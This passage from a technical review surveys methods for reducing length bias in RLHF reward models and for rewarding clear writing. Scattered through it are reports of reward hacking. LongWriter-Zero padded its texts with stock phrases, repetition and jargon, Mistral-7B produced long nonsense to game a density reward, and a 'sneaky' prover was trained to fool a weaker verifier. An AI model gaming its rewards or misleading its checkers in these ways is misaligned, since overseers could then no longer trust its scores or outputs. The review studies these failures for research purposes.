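| Accuracy when raters chose the longer answer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy when raters chose the shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

ODIN removed the correlation between reward and length, which lowered accuracy by about one point. But when raters had chosen the shorter answer, ODIN still picked the longer one more than half the time. This is possible because the correlation is calculated across answers to all the questions, while accuracy is measured by comparing two answers to the same question. A reward with no overall correlation with length can still favour the longer answer within a pair. ODIN's higher accuracy when raters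 chose the longer answer may also be partly legitimate, if answers that win by being fuller are easier to recognise as better.

### Length bias isn't a straight line

Both ODIN and the plain penalty treat the relation between length and reward as a straight line. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, fit a curve instead. Their method, FiMi-RM, starts with an ordinary reward model and leaves its length bias in place. A small neural network, *f*, then learns to predict the reward from the answer's length alone, by maximising |ρ(*r*, *f*(len))|. In the last stage, the reward model trains on

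$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big) + \big|\rho\big(r,\,f(\mathrm{len}(y))\big)\big|$$

The second term in FiMi-RM penalises any correlation between the score and the curve, rather than subtracting the curve from the score, so the reward model has to rank responses on other grounds. Because the bias changes during this training, FiMi-RM alternates between updating the reward model and updating the curve, eight steps each.

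The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped slightly. If α is just large enough to cancel that rise, the plain penalty keeps growing after the curve flattens. A 300-token answer then loses 200α for its last 200 tokens, even though they added no length bonus.

FiMi-RM also had a smaller gap than ODIN between its accuracy on pairs where raters had chosen the longer answer and its accuracy on pairs where they had chosen the shorter one. With Qwen2.5-7B as the base, the two figures were 73.6% and 65.7%, a gap of 8 points. The gap was 24 points for the ordinary reward model, 21 for the length penalty and 19 for ODIN. Overall accuracy was about 70% for all four.

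Some of the rise over the first 100 tokens is probably justified, since a 20-token answer to an open question often leaves things out. FiMi-RM removes that part too. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often favour detailed answers for good reason, and that the true correlation between length and preference may not be zero.

### Restoring length where the question needs it

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, make this objection the basis of their method, adaptive length bias mitigation. They contrast a request to "Explain to me like I'm five", which usually calls for a fuller answer, with a question about what makes garlic spicy, which doesn't. Their reward model has a quality head and a length head like ODIN's, plus a third head that reads only the prompt and sets a weight, *w*(*x*):

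$$r(x,y) = r_Q(x,y) + w(x)\,r_L(x,y)$$

This method keeps the length score but varies its influence from one question to the next. Bu and colleagues compared it with ODIN and with training on data balanced so that the chosen answer is no longer usually the longer one. They used the WebGPT preferences and sorted the pairs into "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" by comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers.

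| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Errors on length-neutral pairs | Errors on length-sensitive pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 64% | 19% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 37% | 44% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 39% | 45% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | −0.02 | 47% | 30% |

Balanced data and ODIN fixed many errors on length-neutral pairs but created even more on length-sensitive ones, so their overall accuracy fell. The adaptive model made fewer new errors and was the only corrected model to match the ordinary model's overall accuracy. However, the pairs were labeled by which answer was longer. That doesn't establish that the question needed a long answer, because a rater can choose a padded answer to a simple question.

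Policies trained on these reward models show that the shortest answers aren't necessarily the best. The balanced data cut the average answer from 261 tokens to 125, but with GPT-4o as the judge, the shorter answers won 25% of comparisons with the ordinary policy's and lost 45%. The policy trained on the adaptive reward model averaged 228 tokens per answer, and it won 37% of its comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 28%. GPT-4o may be biased towards longer answers, so the balanced policy could be better than these results suggest.

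### Changing the training pairs

Another approach leaves the reward model's design alone and gives it different comparisons to learn from. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, build counterfactual pairs, which show what the same answer would have looked like at another length. The extended version states the goal in two conditions, where *R* is the reward, *L* the length of the answer and *C* its content, as Kim and colleagues define them:

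$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial L} \approx 0, \qquad \frac{\partial R}{\partial C} \neq 0$$

Suppose a reward model scores a long answer A above a shorter answer B. Kim and colleagues have GPT-4o-mini write versions of A that keep its meaning but match B's length, by deleting filler, cutting repetition or paraphrasing. If B outscores more than half of these versions, they conclude that A had won because of its length. They sampled about 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer, and 47% met this test.

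The reward model then trains on two kinds of comparison. In one, B should score higher than A′. In the other, A should score higher than A″, a version of A with the same length but worse content, for instance with details removed or facts replaced. The full set had about 412,000 comparisons.

The leftover rice question shows a weakness in the flip test. Let A be the clear 46-word answer, and let B be a plain but less complete one: "Throw it away. Rice left out overnight can make you ill, and reheating won't fix that." Compressing A to about B's length gives something like the dense answer, with its "room temp spore growth". A reward model might well score A above B, and B above the compressed version. Kim and colleagues would conclude that A scored higher than B because of its length, though the reason may have been that A was well explained. They would rank A below B in quality because they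 assume that the clear answer and its compressed version are equally good.

On a test of Chatbot Arena pairs in which people had preferred a much shorter answer, the original reward model scored that answer higher 25% of the time, compared with 49% for the retrained model and 46% for ODIN. The retrained model no longer favoured longer answers, but on these pairs it matched people's preferences no more often than chance. These were small reward models with 3 billion parameters, and they averaged only about 0.5 on RewardBench, a general test of accuracy, before and after the correction.

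### One answer under two prompts

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, first tested how much ordinary reward models rely on the question. They replaced every question in a test set with the words "empty prompt". Six reward models agreed with the raters on 56–64% of pairs with the real questions and 58–65% without them. The models made the same choice in both conditions on at least 88% of pairs. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the raters on 60% of pairs.

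The usual training compares two answers to one prompt. Cai and colleagues add comparisons of one answer under two prompts, which differ only in a length instruction. If a rater's chosen answer has 150 words, the new prompt might add "in 100 words or less", and the reward model has to score the answer lower under that prompt than under the original. For a rejected answer of 80 words, the same instruction should raise the score, because the answer complies. With *x*<sub>1</sub> for the prompt whose limit the chosen answer breaks and *x*<sub>2</sub> for the prompt whose limit the rejected answer meets, the added loss is

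$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x_1,y_w)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(r(x_2,y_l)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The answer is identical on both sides of each comparison, so its length alone can't decide the outcome. The reward model has to relate the length to the request. This gives the model a proper use for length information that it would otherwise treat as a sign of quality.

Both halves are necessary, because most of the improvement disappeared when either was removed. With only the first half, the reward model learned to give an answer a lower score whenever the prompt contained a length instruction, even if the answer followed it. With only the second, it made a similar mistake in the other direction.

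For their main test, Cai and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each pair of answers twice, so that the worse answer was longer in one version and shorter in the other. Ordinary reward models scored the better answer higher 54–61% of the time, compared with 56–68% for ODIN and 70–73% for the new method. The new method needs roughly twice as many training pairs.

A simpler method, adding length instructions to ordinary preference pairs, failed when Cai and colleagues tried it. The reward models soon learned to enforce word limits but became worse at judging quality.

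### Correcting a finished reward model

Developers can also correct a reward model without retraining it. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) estimate how much of an answer's score is due to length from the scores of answers of similar length, then subtract that amount. This raised the benchmark results of 33 reward models by an average of 3.11 points.

The correction by Fein and colleagues works inside the reward model. They took the model's internal numbers for a set of verbose maths solutions and for the concise versions, averaged each group, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference gives a direction, *p*, that represents verbosity. The correction removes that component from each new answer before the last layer scores it:

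$$h' = h - (p^{\top}h)\,p$$

The correction works whether the reward model favours long answers or short ones. Fein and colleagues built a separate direction for everyday requests, using similar requests. Among 64 answers to the same request, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04 across five reward models. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. But if the verbose solutions also explained their steps more fully, *p* represents some explanation as well as wordiness, and the correction removes both.

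Researchers now try to correct for other surface features besides length at this stage. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also measures paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words repeated from the question.

### Judging answers as if they were equally long

An AI judge that favours long answers can spoil the evaluation too, by giving a policy credit for its length. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrects the result with a logistic regression. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, the regression predicts the judge's choice from the model, the instruction and the difference in length. In simplified form,

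$$P(\text{model } m \text{ wins on } x) = \sigma\big(a_m + b_m\,g(\Delta) + c_{m,x}\big)$$

Here *a*<sub>m</sub> reflects the model's overall strength, *c*<sub>m,x</sub> how well it handles instruction *x*, and Δ how much longer its answer is than the opponent's. The function *g* rescales that difference and is zero when the lengths are equal. After fitting the regression, the program sets Δ to zero and averages the predicted probabilities over all instructions to get the length-controlled win rate.

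Suppose a model wins 60% of the time on some instruction, which corresponds to an input of 0.41 to the logistic function. If length contributes 0.30 of that, removing it leaves 0.11, which gives a corrected win rate of 53%. According to *RainbowPO*, the correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98.

Researchers still regularly use length-controlled win rates. Zhao et al., Kim et al. and Fein et al. all report them in their 2026 papers. Arena makes a similar adjustment to human votes. The recent Skywork and AllenAI reward models rely on curated training data, which Fein et al. found can overcorrect for length.

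The regression predicts what the judge would choose if the lengths were equal, which isn't a measure of clarity. Hu, Song and colleagues, in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length affects an AI judge mainly through what they call information mass, the amount of information in an answer. If so, when two answers are the same length, the judge should tend to favour the one with more information, which a reader might find harder to read.

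### How the methods compare

Four later teams compared their own methods with ODIN, so it serves as the common reference point. The next table shows the results of training policies with each reward. "Shorter" means shorter than the answers of the policy trained on the ordinary reward model.

| Study | Measure | Ordinary reward | ODIN | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues (fitted curve) | Length-controlled win rate | 58.6% | 58.9%, 4% shorter | 62.2%, 31% shorter |
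| Bu and colleagues (adaptive) | Wins minus losses against the ordinary policy | 0 | −3 points, 21% shorter | +9 points, 13% shorter |
| Kim and colleagues (counterfactual pairs) | Length-controlled win rate | 19.0% | 12.2%, 50% shorter | 37.2%, 45% shorter |
| Cai and colleagues (two prompts) | Win rate against the starting model | 40.3% | 45.0%, 44% shorter | 49.3%, 54% shorter |

Figures in different rows can't be compared directly, because the models, opponents and training methods differ. Each new method beat ODIN in tests run by that method's developers, and ODIN's results ranged from clearly better than the ordinary reward to clearly worse. In Kim and colleagues' version, ODIN did worse than a policy with no reward training, which scored 17.0%. Teams tend to tune their own method more carefully than a rival's, and nobody has run all five under the same conditions. The reward models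 were also small, with at most 13 billion parameters.

Part of the apparent improvement comes from how the evaluation corrects for length. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the length-controlled win rate rose by 18 points, while the ordinary win rate rose by only 4, from 28.5% to 32.6%. Most of the gain was therefore credit for winning with shorter answers, which is fair if the missing words were padding. In Zhao and colleagues' test, the ordinary win rate rose from 61.7% to 67.3%, a larger gain than in the length-controlled rate, so the correction can't account for that improvement.

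### Are the shorter answers clearer?

Several of these researchers assume that cutting length helps the reader. Kim and colleagues write that a bias towards length leads models to put "verbosity over clarity". Chen and colleagues expect less wordy answers to help people who struggle to process a lot of information quickly, but neither team tested whether shorter answers help readers.

Chen and colleagues came closest when they asked eight college students to choose between answers from policies trained with ODIN and answers from policies trained with a length penalty. The guidelines covered clarity and precision, but also brevity, directness and how well the answer met the user's intent. The students preferred ODIN's answers, but they recorded only an overall choice, so we don't know how much clarity influenced it. The researchers also matched the policies for average length, which made sense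 for comparing the two methods but means the study can't show whether shorter answers are clearer than longer ones.

The other teams relied on AI judges or on tests with known answers. Zhao and colleagues added MT-Bench, which tests conversation, and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions. Bu and colleagues used GPT-4o's preferences, and Cai and colleagues also used a model as judge. Fein and colleagues measured whether maths solutions were correct. None of them asked people how easy an answer was to understand or timed anyone reading it.

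In theory, some of these methods could reward density directly. Suppose longer answers usually do contain more useful content, *c*. A reward equal to *c* would then correlate with length, and ODIN and FiMi-RM would penalise that correlation. The simplest way to remove it is to subtract a charge for length:

$$r_Q = c - k\,\mathrm{len}, \qquad k = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(c,\mathrm{len})}{\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{len})}$$

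This reward is high for answers that contain more than is usual for their length. If answers typically gain one point of content for every 25 extra words, *k* is 0.04. The dense rice answer makes four points in 19 words and scores 3.24, while the clear answer makes the same four points in 46 words and scores 2.16. A reward model whose scores don't correlate with length can therefore still contain a hidden length penalty. It is not known whether ODIN and FiMi-RM learned one. Their developers could find out by scoring clear and compressed versions of the same content.

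The other methods carry less of this risk. If counterfactual training worked perfectly, the clear and dense answers would receive the same score. By the formula for the best policy, equal scores leave the odds between two answers the same as in the starting model, so training would neither encourage density nor reduce it. The two-prompt comparisons don't compare a clear answer with a dense one. Adaptive mitigation could even protect explanations on questions where raters liked fuller answers, but it does so by rewarding length, which also rewards padding.

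The shorter answers in these experiments may well have been clearer. Ordinary reward training had made many of the policies wordy, so there was padding to remove. In Cai and colleagues' test, the average answer became less than half as long while the policy's win rate rose. The same methods might do more harm to a model that already writes tersely.

### What a word limit cost Anthropic

Developers can also instruct a trained model to limit the length of its responses. Anthropic's April 2026 postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, describes one such instruction in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The newly released Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, which the company said made it smarter on hard problems but used more tokens. Anthropic responded through training, product changes and the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's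 request.

In one line of that prompt, Anthropic instructed the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to limit final responses to 100 words unless the task required more detail. (A tool call is a step such as running a command or opening a file.) Anthropic released the change on April 16, after several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. When users complained that Claude had become worse, the company ran a wider set of evaluations, removing lines of the prompt one at a time to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

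Anthropic traced the complaints, which had begun in early March, to two other changes besides the instruction: a lower default setting for how long the model reasons, and a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning. It also says the word limit hurt coding quality in combination with other changes to the prompt. The 3% figure comes from a single evaluation, and the earlier tests had missed the problem.

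Even so, the episode shows that brevity can make an agent's coding worse as well as slow the reader down. The text an agent writes between steps may also serve as its working notes, and a 25-word limit leaves little room to record why it chose one fix over another. The exception for tasks that needed more detail covered only the final response. Anthropic reported the effect on coding but didn't say whether users found the shorter messages easier to follow.

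## Can clarity itself be rewarded?

Clarity can be rewarded to some extent. In the best test so far, researchers trained a model to write maths solutions that a much weaker model could check, and people then found the solutions easier to check too. The method made the model less accurate, although a later version seems to avoid most of that loss. Other researchers have tried rewards based on how evenly a text spreads its information, whether its length suits the task, and how much a reader learns from it, but few of them tested the results on readers.

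These methods need a substitute for human readers, because having people read every answer during training is too slow and expensive. An ordinary AI judge is a poor substitute if it understands compressed prose more easily than people do. One way to reward clarity is therefore to use a grader that misses the points people would miss.

### A weaker model as the reader

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI first tested training without such a grader in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They took a model from the GPT-4 family that had learned from human-written maths and trained it on school word problems, rewarding only correct final answers. Accuracy rose, but the model began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions grew longer. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, even when the answers were right. Training didn't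 penalise length, so pressure to save words can't explain this.

Contractors then had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They judged the starting model's solutions reliably, but were slower and less accurate with the trained model's. Accuracy fell most on problems the model often got wrong, where checking matters most. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors as with solutions from a less heavily trained model.

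The remedy was a game between a strong model, the prover, which writes solutions, and a weak one, the verifier, which scores them. Each round has four steps:

1. The verifier trains on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, and learns to score the correct ones higher. It uses the same Bradley-Terry loss as an ordinary reward model.
2. The prover writes solutions to a separate set of problems. Its prompt gives it one of two roles at random, "helpful" or "sneaky".
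3. The helpful prover earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. The sneaky prover earns one for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.
4. The new solutions go into the verifier's training data. Both models return to their starting state, and the next round begins.

The sneaky role keeps the verifier from relying on superficial signs of good work. If the verifier accepts incorrect solutions with a certain phrase or layout in one round, it trains on them in the next.

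For each problem and role, the prover writes a batch of solutions. The reward depends on *V*′, which is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the whole batch:

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions, and the verifier scores them 4, 3, 1 and 0, for an average of 2. If the first solution is wrong and the others are right, their rewards are −2, +1, −1 and −1. Two correct solutions get negative rewards because the verifier gave them low confidence scores, so the game trains the prover to improve its explanations as well as its answers.

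Kirchner and colleagues tested the result on 75 contractors, who made 15,983 judgements under the same 45-second limit. Over successive rounds, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end they did about as well as they had with the starting model's solutions, although the prover now solved many more problems.

The game worked when the verifier had used roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. When it had used only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were poor. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to check. The researchers can't rule out that badly chosen settings caused these failures, but the last result fits the worry that a capable AI judge reads too well to stand in for a person.

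A solution that is easy to check isn't always pleasant to read. In one of OpenAI's examples, the problem is to find the age of a girl's father. The starting model answered in two short sentences, while the prover from the last round stated each calculation before doing it and repeated facts from the question. That helps someone checking the working under time pressure, but other readers might call it padding. The game also needs problems with known answers, and the researchers tried it only on school maths.

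### What the game costs in accuracy

The game achieved about half of the accuracy gain that came from rewarding correct answers alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the final accuracy at 60% with the game and 80% with the correctness reward alone, which would mean that the model started at about 40%. Kirchner and colleagues call the shortfall a "legibility tax". They suspected that it arose partly because the prover had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text. A second model could instead turn rough working into a readable solution.

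Kim and Lee built this version by first training a solver only to get correct answers, then training a translator to rewrite its solutions. The translator had to keep the solver's answer and get a high score from a small verifier. A sneaky translator argued for wrong answers, as in the original game.

| Model | Accuracy on school maths |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
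| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so accuracy hardly changed. The comparison with the ordinary game is less reliable, because that game kept only about a quarter of the solver's gain here, versus half in the original study. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the prover could not reason before writing its solution, which may have hurt its performance.

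They also didn't test the translations on people. They observed that the text became shorter and more structured over the rounds, but that could mean the solutions became either clearer or denser. Because the translator has to keep the solver's answer, it will sometimes write a tidy explanation of a wrong answer. The verifier should give such explanations low scores, but a user who sees only the text won't get that warning.

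OpenAI concluded from its experiment that training should attend to "clarity and ease of verification" as well as correctness, but didn't say whether it had used the game to train any product. Kernion, the Anthropic engineer, has described rewarding simple explanations as a counterweight to training on maths and code. Clark and colleagues also point out that developers can reward effective communication, citing the plainer writing of Opus 5.5. None of them gives the formula for a reward used to train a released model.

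### Spreading information evenly

A different approach starts from the uniform information density hypothesis, the idea that speakers try to spread information evenly so that no single word carries too much. Psycholinguists measure a word's information by its surprisal, −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of the word given the words before it. More surprising words take longer to read.

In *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization*, Li and Xu (2026) give the example "My boss confirmed that we were absolutely crazy". In a model they trained, the probability of "we" right after "confirmed" was 0.0005, or about 11 bits of surprisal. The probability of "that" was about 0.5, or 1 bit. Including "that" signals that a clause is coming, so "we" should be less surprising. After "My boss thinks", the word "I" already had a probability of 0.63, so "that" would add little. Clark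 and colleagues' small model lost this distinction when a length penalty taught it to drop "that" every time.

Li and Xu turned the theory into a reward. Let ℓ<sub>t</sub> be the log probability of token *t*, and let *T* be the number of tokens. Leaving out a small constant that keeps the calculation stable, the reward is

$$U_{\text{local}} = \frac{1}{T-2}\sum_{t=1}^{T-2}\big|\ell_t - 2\ell_{t+1} + \ell_{t+2}\big|, \qquad r = \beta\big(\alpha\,U_{\text{global}} - (1-\alpha)\,U_{\text{local}}\big)$$

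*U*<sub>local</sub> measures how sharply the information jumps from one token to the next, and the reward falls as *U*<sub>local</sub> rises. *U*<sub>global</sub> is the standard deviation of the log probabilities over the whole answer, and the reward rises with it. A long text naturally has easy and hard stretches, such as a greeting followed by a technical explanation, so Li and Xu penalise sudden jumps but not gradual changes. They got the best results with α at 0.25. Here β only scales the reward and is unrelated to any KL penalty.

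Three tokens with log probabilities of −2, −8 and −2 have a high local score of 12 because the values change sharply. Log probabilities of −1, −1 and −1 give a score of 0, and so do −8, −8 and −8. Text in which every word is easy to predict can therefore get the same local score as text in which every word is hard to predict.

Like DPO, the method trains on preference pairs. A reward model picked the preferred answers, so people weren't directly involved. The method performed about as well as SimPO, which is simpler and rewards the average log probability. With GPT-4 as the judge, its length-controlled win rate was 49.0%, against 51.9% for SimPO. With a Llama model as the judge, the figures were 63.2% and 60.8%. Li and Xu put the random error at about 2.5 points either way.

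They also tested whether the trained model predicted "that" in the right places, using more than 4,700 sentences from recorded telephone conversations. Its prediction was the better option in 21.5% of them, compared with 20.2% for SimPO and 17.8% for the baseline. All three models did badly, mostly because they predicted "that" where it added nothing. Each model's own probabilities also determined which uses of "that" counted as helpful, so the test differed slightly between models.

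Some versions of the reward were easy to exploit. When Li and Xu rewarded another model, Mistral-7B, only for spreading information evenly across the whole answer, its answers grew to an average of 7,221 tokens. They suspect that long stretches of nonsense lowered the variation in information. When they rewarded only variation instead, the average was 812 tokens.

A more basic problem is that the policy itself supplies the probabilities. A phrase can be predictable to a model trained on millions of technical documents and still slow a human reader. Clark and colleagues cite research showing that larger language models often predict human reading times less well than smaller ones, and that limiting a model's memory improves its predictions. If developers want to reward evenly spread information, a small model with limited memory may be a better source of probabilities than the model they are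 training.

### Scorers for long answers

Most answers have no known result to check and no single ideal wording. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) built PrefBERT, a small model with 150 million parameters, to score such answers. It compares a new answer with a reference answer and predicts a quality rating from 1 to 5. They trained it on about 19,000 rated answers, then used its ratings as the reward for a 3-billion-parameter policy. For comparison, they trained the same policy with a general reward model that uses no reference answer.

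| Reward | Average words | GPT-4's rating | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 194 | 3.59 | 3.21 |
| General reward model | 710 | 3.99 | 2.55 |
| PrefBERT | 258 | 3.98 | 3.36 |

With the general reward model, answers reached the 1,024-token limit within 60 training steps. GPT-4 rated these answers as highly as the PrefBERT ones, but people rated them well below the starting model's. Four of the paper's authors did the human rating, judging answers to 150 prompts without knowing which model wrote them. Their preference for the PrefBERT answers is still useful evidence that a scorer can improve answers without making them much longer.

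The PrefBERT policy also used Markdown formatting, such as headings and lists, in 81% of its answers, up from 29% for the starting model. The raters often described formatted answers as more readable. Headings help people find things, but a model can add them without making the prose clearer.

Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, trained a model to write texts of up to several thousand words and gave it a separate reward for length. Another language model first reads the request and predicts a suitable range. A request for a 3,000-word essay gets a range of 2,700 to 3,300 words. "How do I start writing my thesis from scratch" gets 400 to 800, because the user wants advice and not a thesis. For a text of length ℓ, the reward is

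$$r_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} \ell / L_{\text{lower}} & \text{if } \ell < L_{\text{lower}} \\ 1 & \text{if } L_{\text{lower}} \le \ell \le L_{\text{upper}} \\ (L_{\max}-\ell)/(L_{\max}-L_{\text{upper}}) & \text{if } \ell > L_{\text{upper}} \end{cases}$$

Unlike a per-word penalty, this reward gives the policy no reason to compress an answer that is already within the range. Suppose the range for the leftover rice question were 40 to 60 words. The clear answer, at 46 words, would earn 1, and the dense one, at 19, would earn 0.48. But the policy could earn the same length reward as the clear answer by keeping the dense style and fitting nine or ten points into 46 words, so the range gives it no incentive to explain them.

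The full reward gives equal weight to length, a score from a reward model trained on people's preferences about writing, and a check for structure and repetition. The finished model got the highest overall score on WritingBench, 8.69 out of 10, and three human annotators tended to prefer its writing to that of two much larger models. These comparisons measured general quality, so they don't show how much clarity improved.

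Wu and colleagues describe how their model exploited the reward. It relied on stock openings such as "Early morning...", which the reward model scored well. It filled space by repeating earlier passages in slightly different words. It also inserted sophisticated-sounding terms that made the text look more expert without adding substance. A reward model trained on preferences can therefore encourage jargon, which a reward for clarity should remove.

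### Formulas and human examples

A formula takes less compute than a learned scorer and is easier to inspect. *Shielded RecRL* (2026) uses one to train a model that explains book recommendations. The formula rewards explanations that are about 40 words long, use keywords that match the reader's interests, and have complete sentences with proper punctuation. An explanation can meet all of these conditions without saying why the reader might like the book.

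Readability formulas have the same weakness. Splitting a 20-word sentence into two 10-word sentences raises its Flesch score by about 10 points, even if no words change. A policy trained on the formula could learn to chop up its sentences and remove the "because" or "although" that connected them. It could also learn to use short, obscure words such as "spore" instead of long, familiar ones.

Human writing can serve as a standard instead. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri et al., 2026) adds a second reward to the one for correct results. A discriminator model learns to tell the policy's output from human examples, and the policy gets a higher reward when its output looks human. In bug fixing, this led to much smaller code changes, with the same success rate as training on correctness alone. Smaller changes are probably easier to review. For prose, the benefit depends on the examples,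 since a model that learned from contracts would learn to interrupt its sentences with long definitions.

### Asking for clarity in a rubric

A rubric can list specific faults instead of a general requirement to be clear. One criterion might require a definition of any term a newcomer wouldn't know, and another might deduct points for details that don't help answer the question. An AI judge can check for undefined terms more reliably than it can guess how a paragraph feels to read.

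But a judge can be given the right criteria and still apply them badly. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 and the human raters the same criteria, which included clarity, organisation and conciseness. GPT-4 gave the 710-word answers an average score of 3.99, while people gave them 2.55.

A clarity criterion also has to outweigh the facts that a denser answer can fit in. In the earlier example with ten facts, it had to be worth more than three of them. Another option is to give credit for a fact only to the extent that the reader understands it:

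$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,c_i\,u_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here *w*<sub>i</sub> is the weight of fact *i*, *c*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the answer contains it and 0 if not, and *u*<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the intended reader understands it. Suppose a clear answer contains six of the ten facts and readers understand all six, while a dense answer contains nine and readers understand 60% of them. The clear answer scores 0.60 and the dense one 0.54. Even without a separate bonus for clarity, the clear answer scores higher whenever readers understand less than two thirds of the dense one.

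This is only an illustration, and it doesn't specify how to measure *u*<sub>i</sub>. A strong judge that fills gaps for itself would set it close to 1 for every fact, making the score nearly the same as the ordinary rubric's. The policy could also raise its score by defining words that everybody knows, or by replacing an exact term with a vague one that readers think they understand.

### Testing what the reader learned

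The most direct way to measure understanding is to ask questions. Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *KnowledgeGain*, measure a science article by how much better people answer questions after reading it:

$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy after reading} - \text{accuracy before reading}$$

They also report the gain as a share of the possible improvement, dividing it by 1 minus the earlier accuracy. A reader whose accuracy rises from 20% to 80% gains 60 of a possible 80 points, or 75%.

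Thirty science and engineering undergraduates read about 30 research topics, each in one of three forms: a paper's abstract, a professional news article or a social media post. They answered the same six questions on each topic before and after reading, without looking back at the text. The median gain was about 60 points for news articles and 50 for abstracts, but the difference was not statistically significant. Posts produced much smaller gains.

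Testing people on every draft would be too slow, so Soós and colleagues built a simulated reader from a language model. A plain model was a bad substitute for human readers because it answered too accurately and never answered "I don't know". Telling it to act like a particular kind of student made little difference.

They therefore restricted what the simulated reader could use. It writes a short note of what it remembers from the article, then answers from that note alone. It also gives a probability for each option, including "I do not know", and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities. The memory limit reduced the unrealistically high accuracy of the answers, but allowing for uncertainty brought the biggest improvement. The simulated reader still had more knowledge than the students before reading the article.

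Soós and colleagues used the simulated reader to rank articles and filter training data. In a second human study, people learned more from the articles it selected than from those from a strong baseline. This is some of the best evidence that a simulated reader can help real readers, although choosing among finished articles optimizes the score less strongly than training a policy on it would.

A policy could do well on the test by stating the likely answers prominently and neglecting everything else, so a developer would need new questions that the policy can't anticipate. The score also doesn't account for reading time. The news articles took longest to read, and a padded article could score as well as a concise one if readers finished both. Dividing the gain by reading time would penalise padding, as well as writing so dense that people have to reread it. But it might favour a post that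 teaches one fact in ten seconds, so the developer would also have to require a minimum level of understanding.

### Choosing a stand-in

The stand-ins differ in what they need and in how a model could exploit them.

| Stand-in for the reader | What it needs | How the score could rise without clearer writing |
|---|---|---|
| A person comparing answers | Paid time for each comparison | More length, confidence or formatting |
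| A weaker model checking work | Problems with known answers | Spelling out obvious steps |
| A model's word predictions | Little beyond preference pairs | Repetitive or evenly dense text |
| A formula | Almost nothing | Chopped sentences and short, obscure words |
| A scorer trained on ratings | Thousands of rated answers | Stock phrases, headings and technical-sounding words |
| Human examples | Good writing on similar tasks | Copying human habits, including bad ones |
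| A comprehension test | Questions, and people to calibrate the simulated reader | Writing to the test |

Only the prover-verifier game and the discriminator keep training the stand-in as the policy changes. The game goes further because its sneaky prover searches for weaknesses in the verifier before the helpful prover learns to exploit them. A comprehension test could be strengthened in the same way. One model would try to write articles that score well but teach little, and the simulated reader would learn to do badly on the test after reading them.

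But retraining doesn't guarantee that the stand-in keeps judging as a person would. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover for the verifier's score alone, retraining made the verifier harder to exploit, but contractors became no better at judging the solutions. That pilot study had only ten contractors and some design flaws, but it suggests that a developer should keep checking the stand-in against real readers.

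### Clear to whom?

Clarity depends on the reader, so a single score may not capture it. "Room temp spore growth" might be clear to a food microbiologist, who would find a longer explanation tedious. A reward fitted to the average reader could produce answers that are too dense for newcomers and too drawn out for experts.

The objection is weaker for sentence structure than for vocabulary and background, because readers differ much more in what they need explained than in which sentence structures they find clear. Even lawyers, who read contracts for a living, remembered more of a contract when it was in plain English, just as other people did. Penalizing long interruptions between subject and verb would probably help both groups.

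Developers can make the reward depend on a stated reader. The reward model would take the question, a description of the reader and the answer as input, and learn to give the same answer different scores for different readers. Cai and colleagues did something similar for length when they scored the same answer under prompts with different word limits. Instead of "in 100 words or less", the prompt could include "for someone who has never studied biology".

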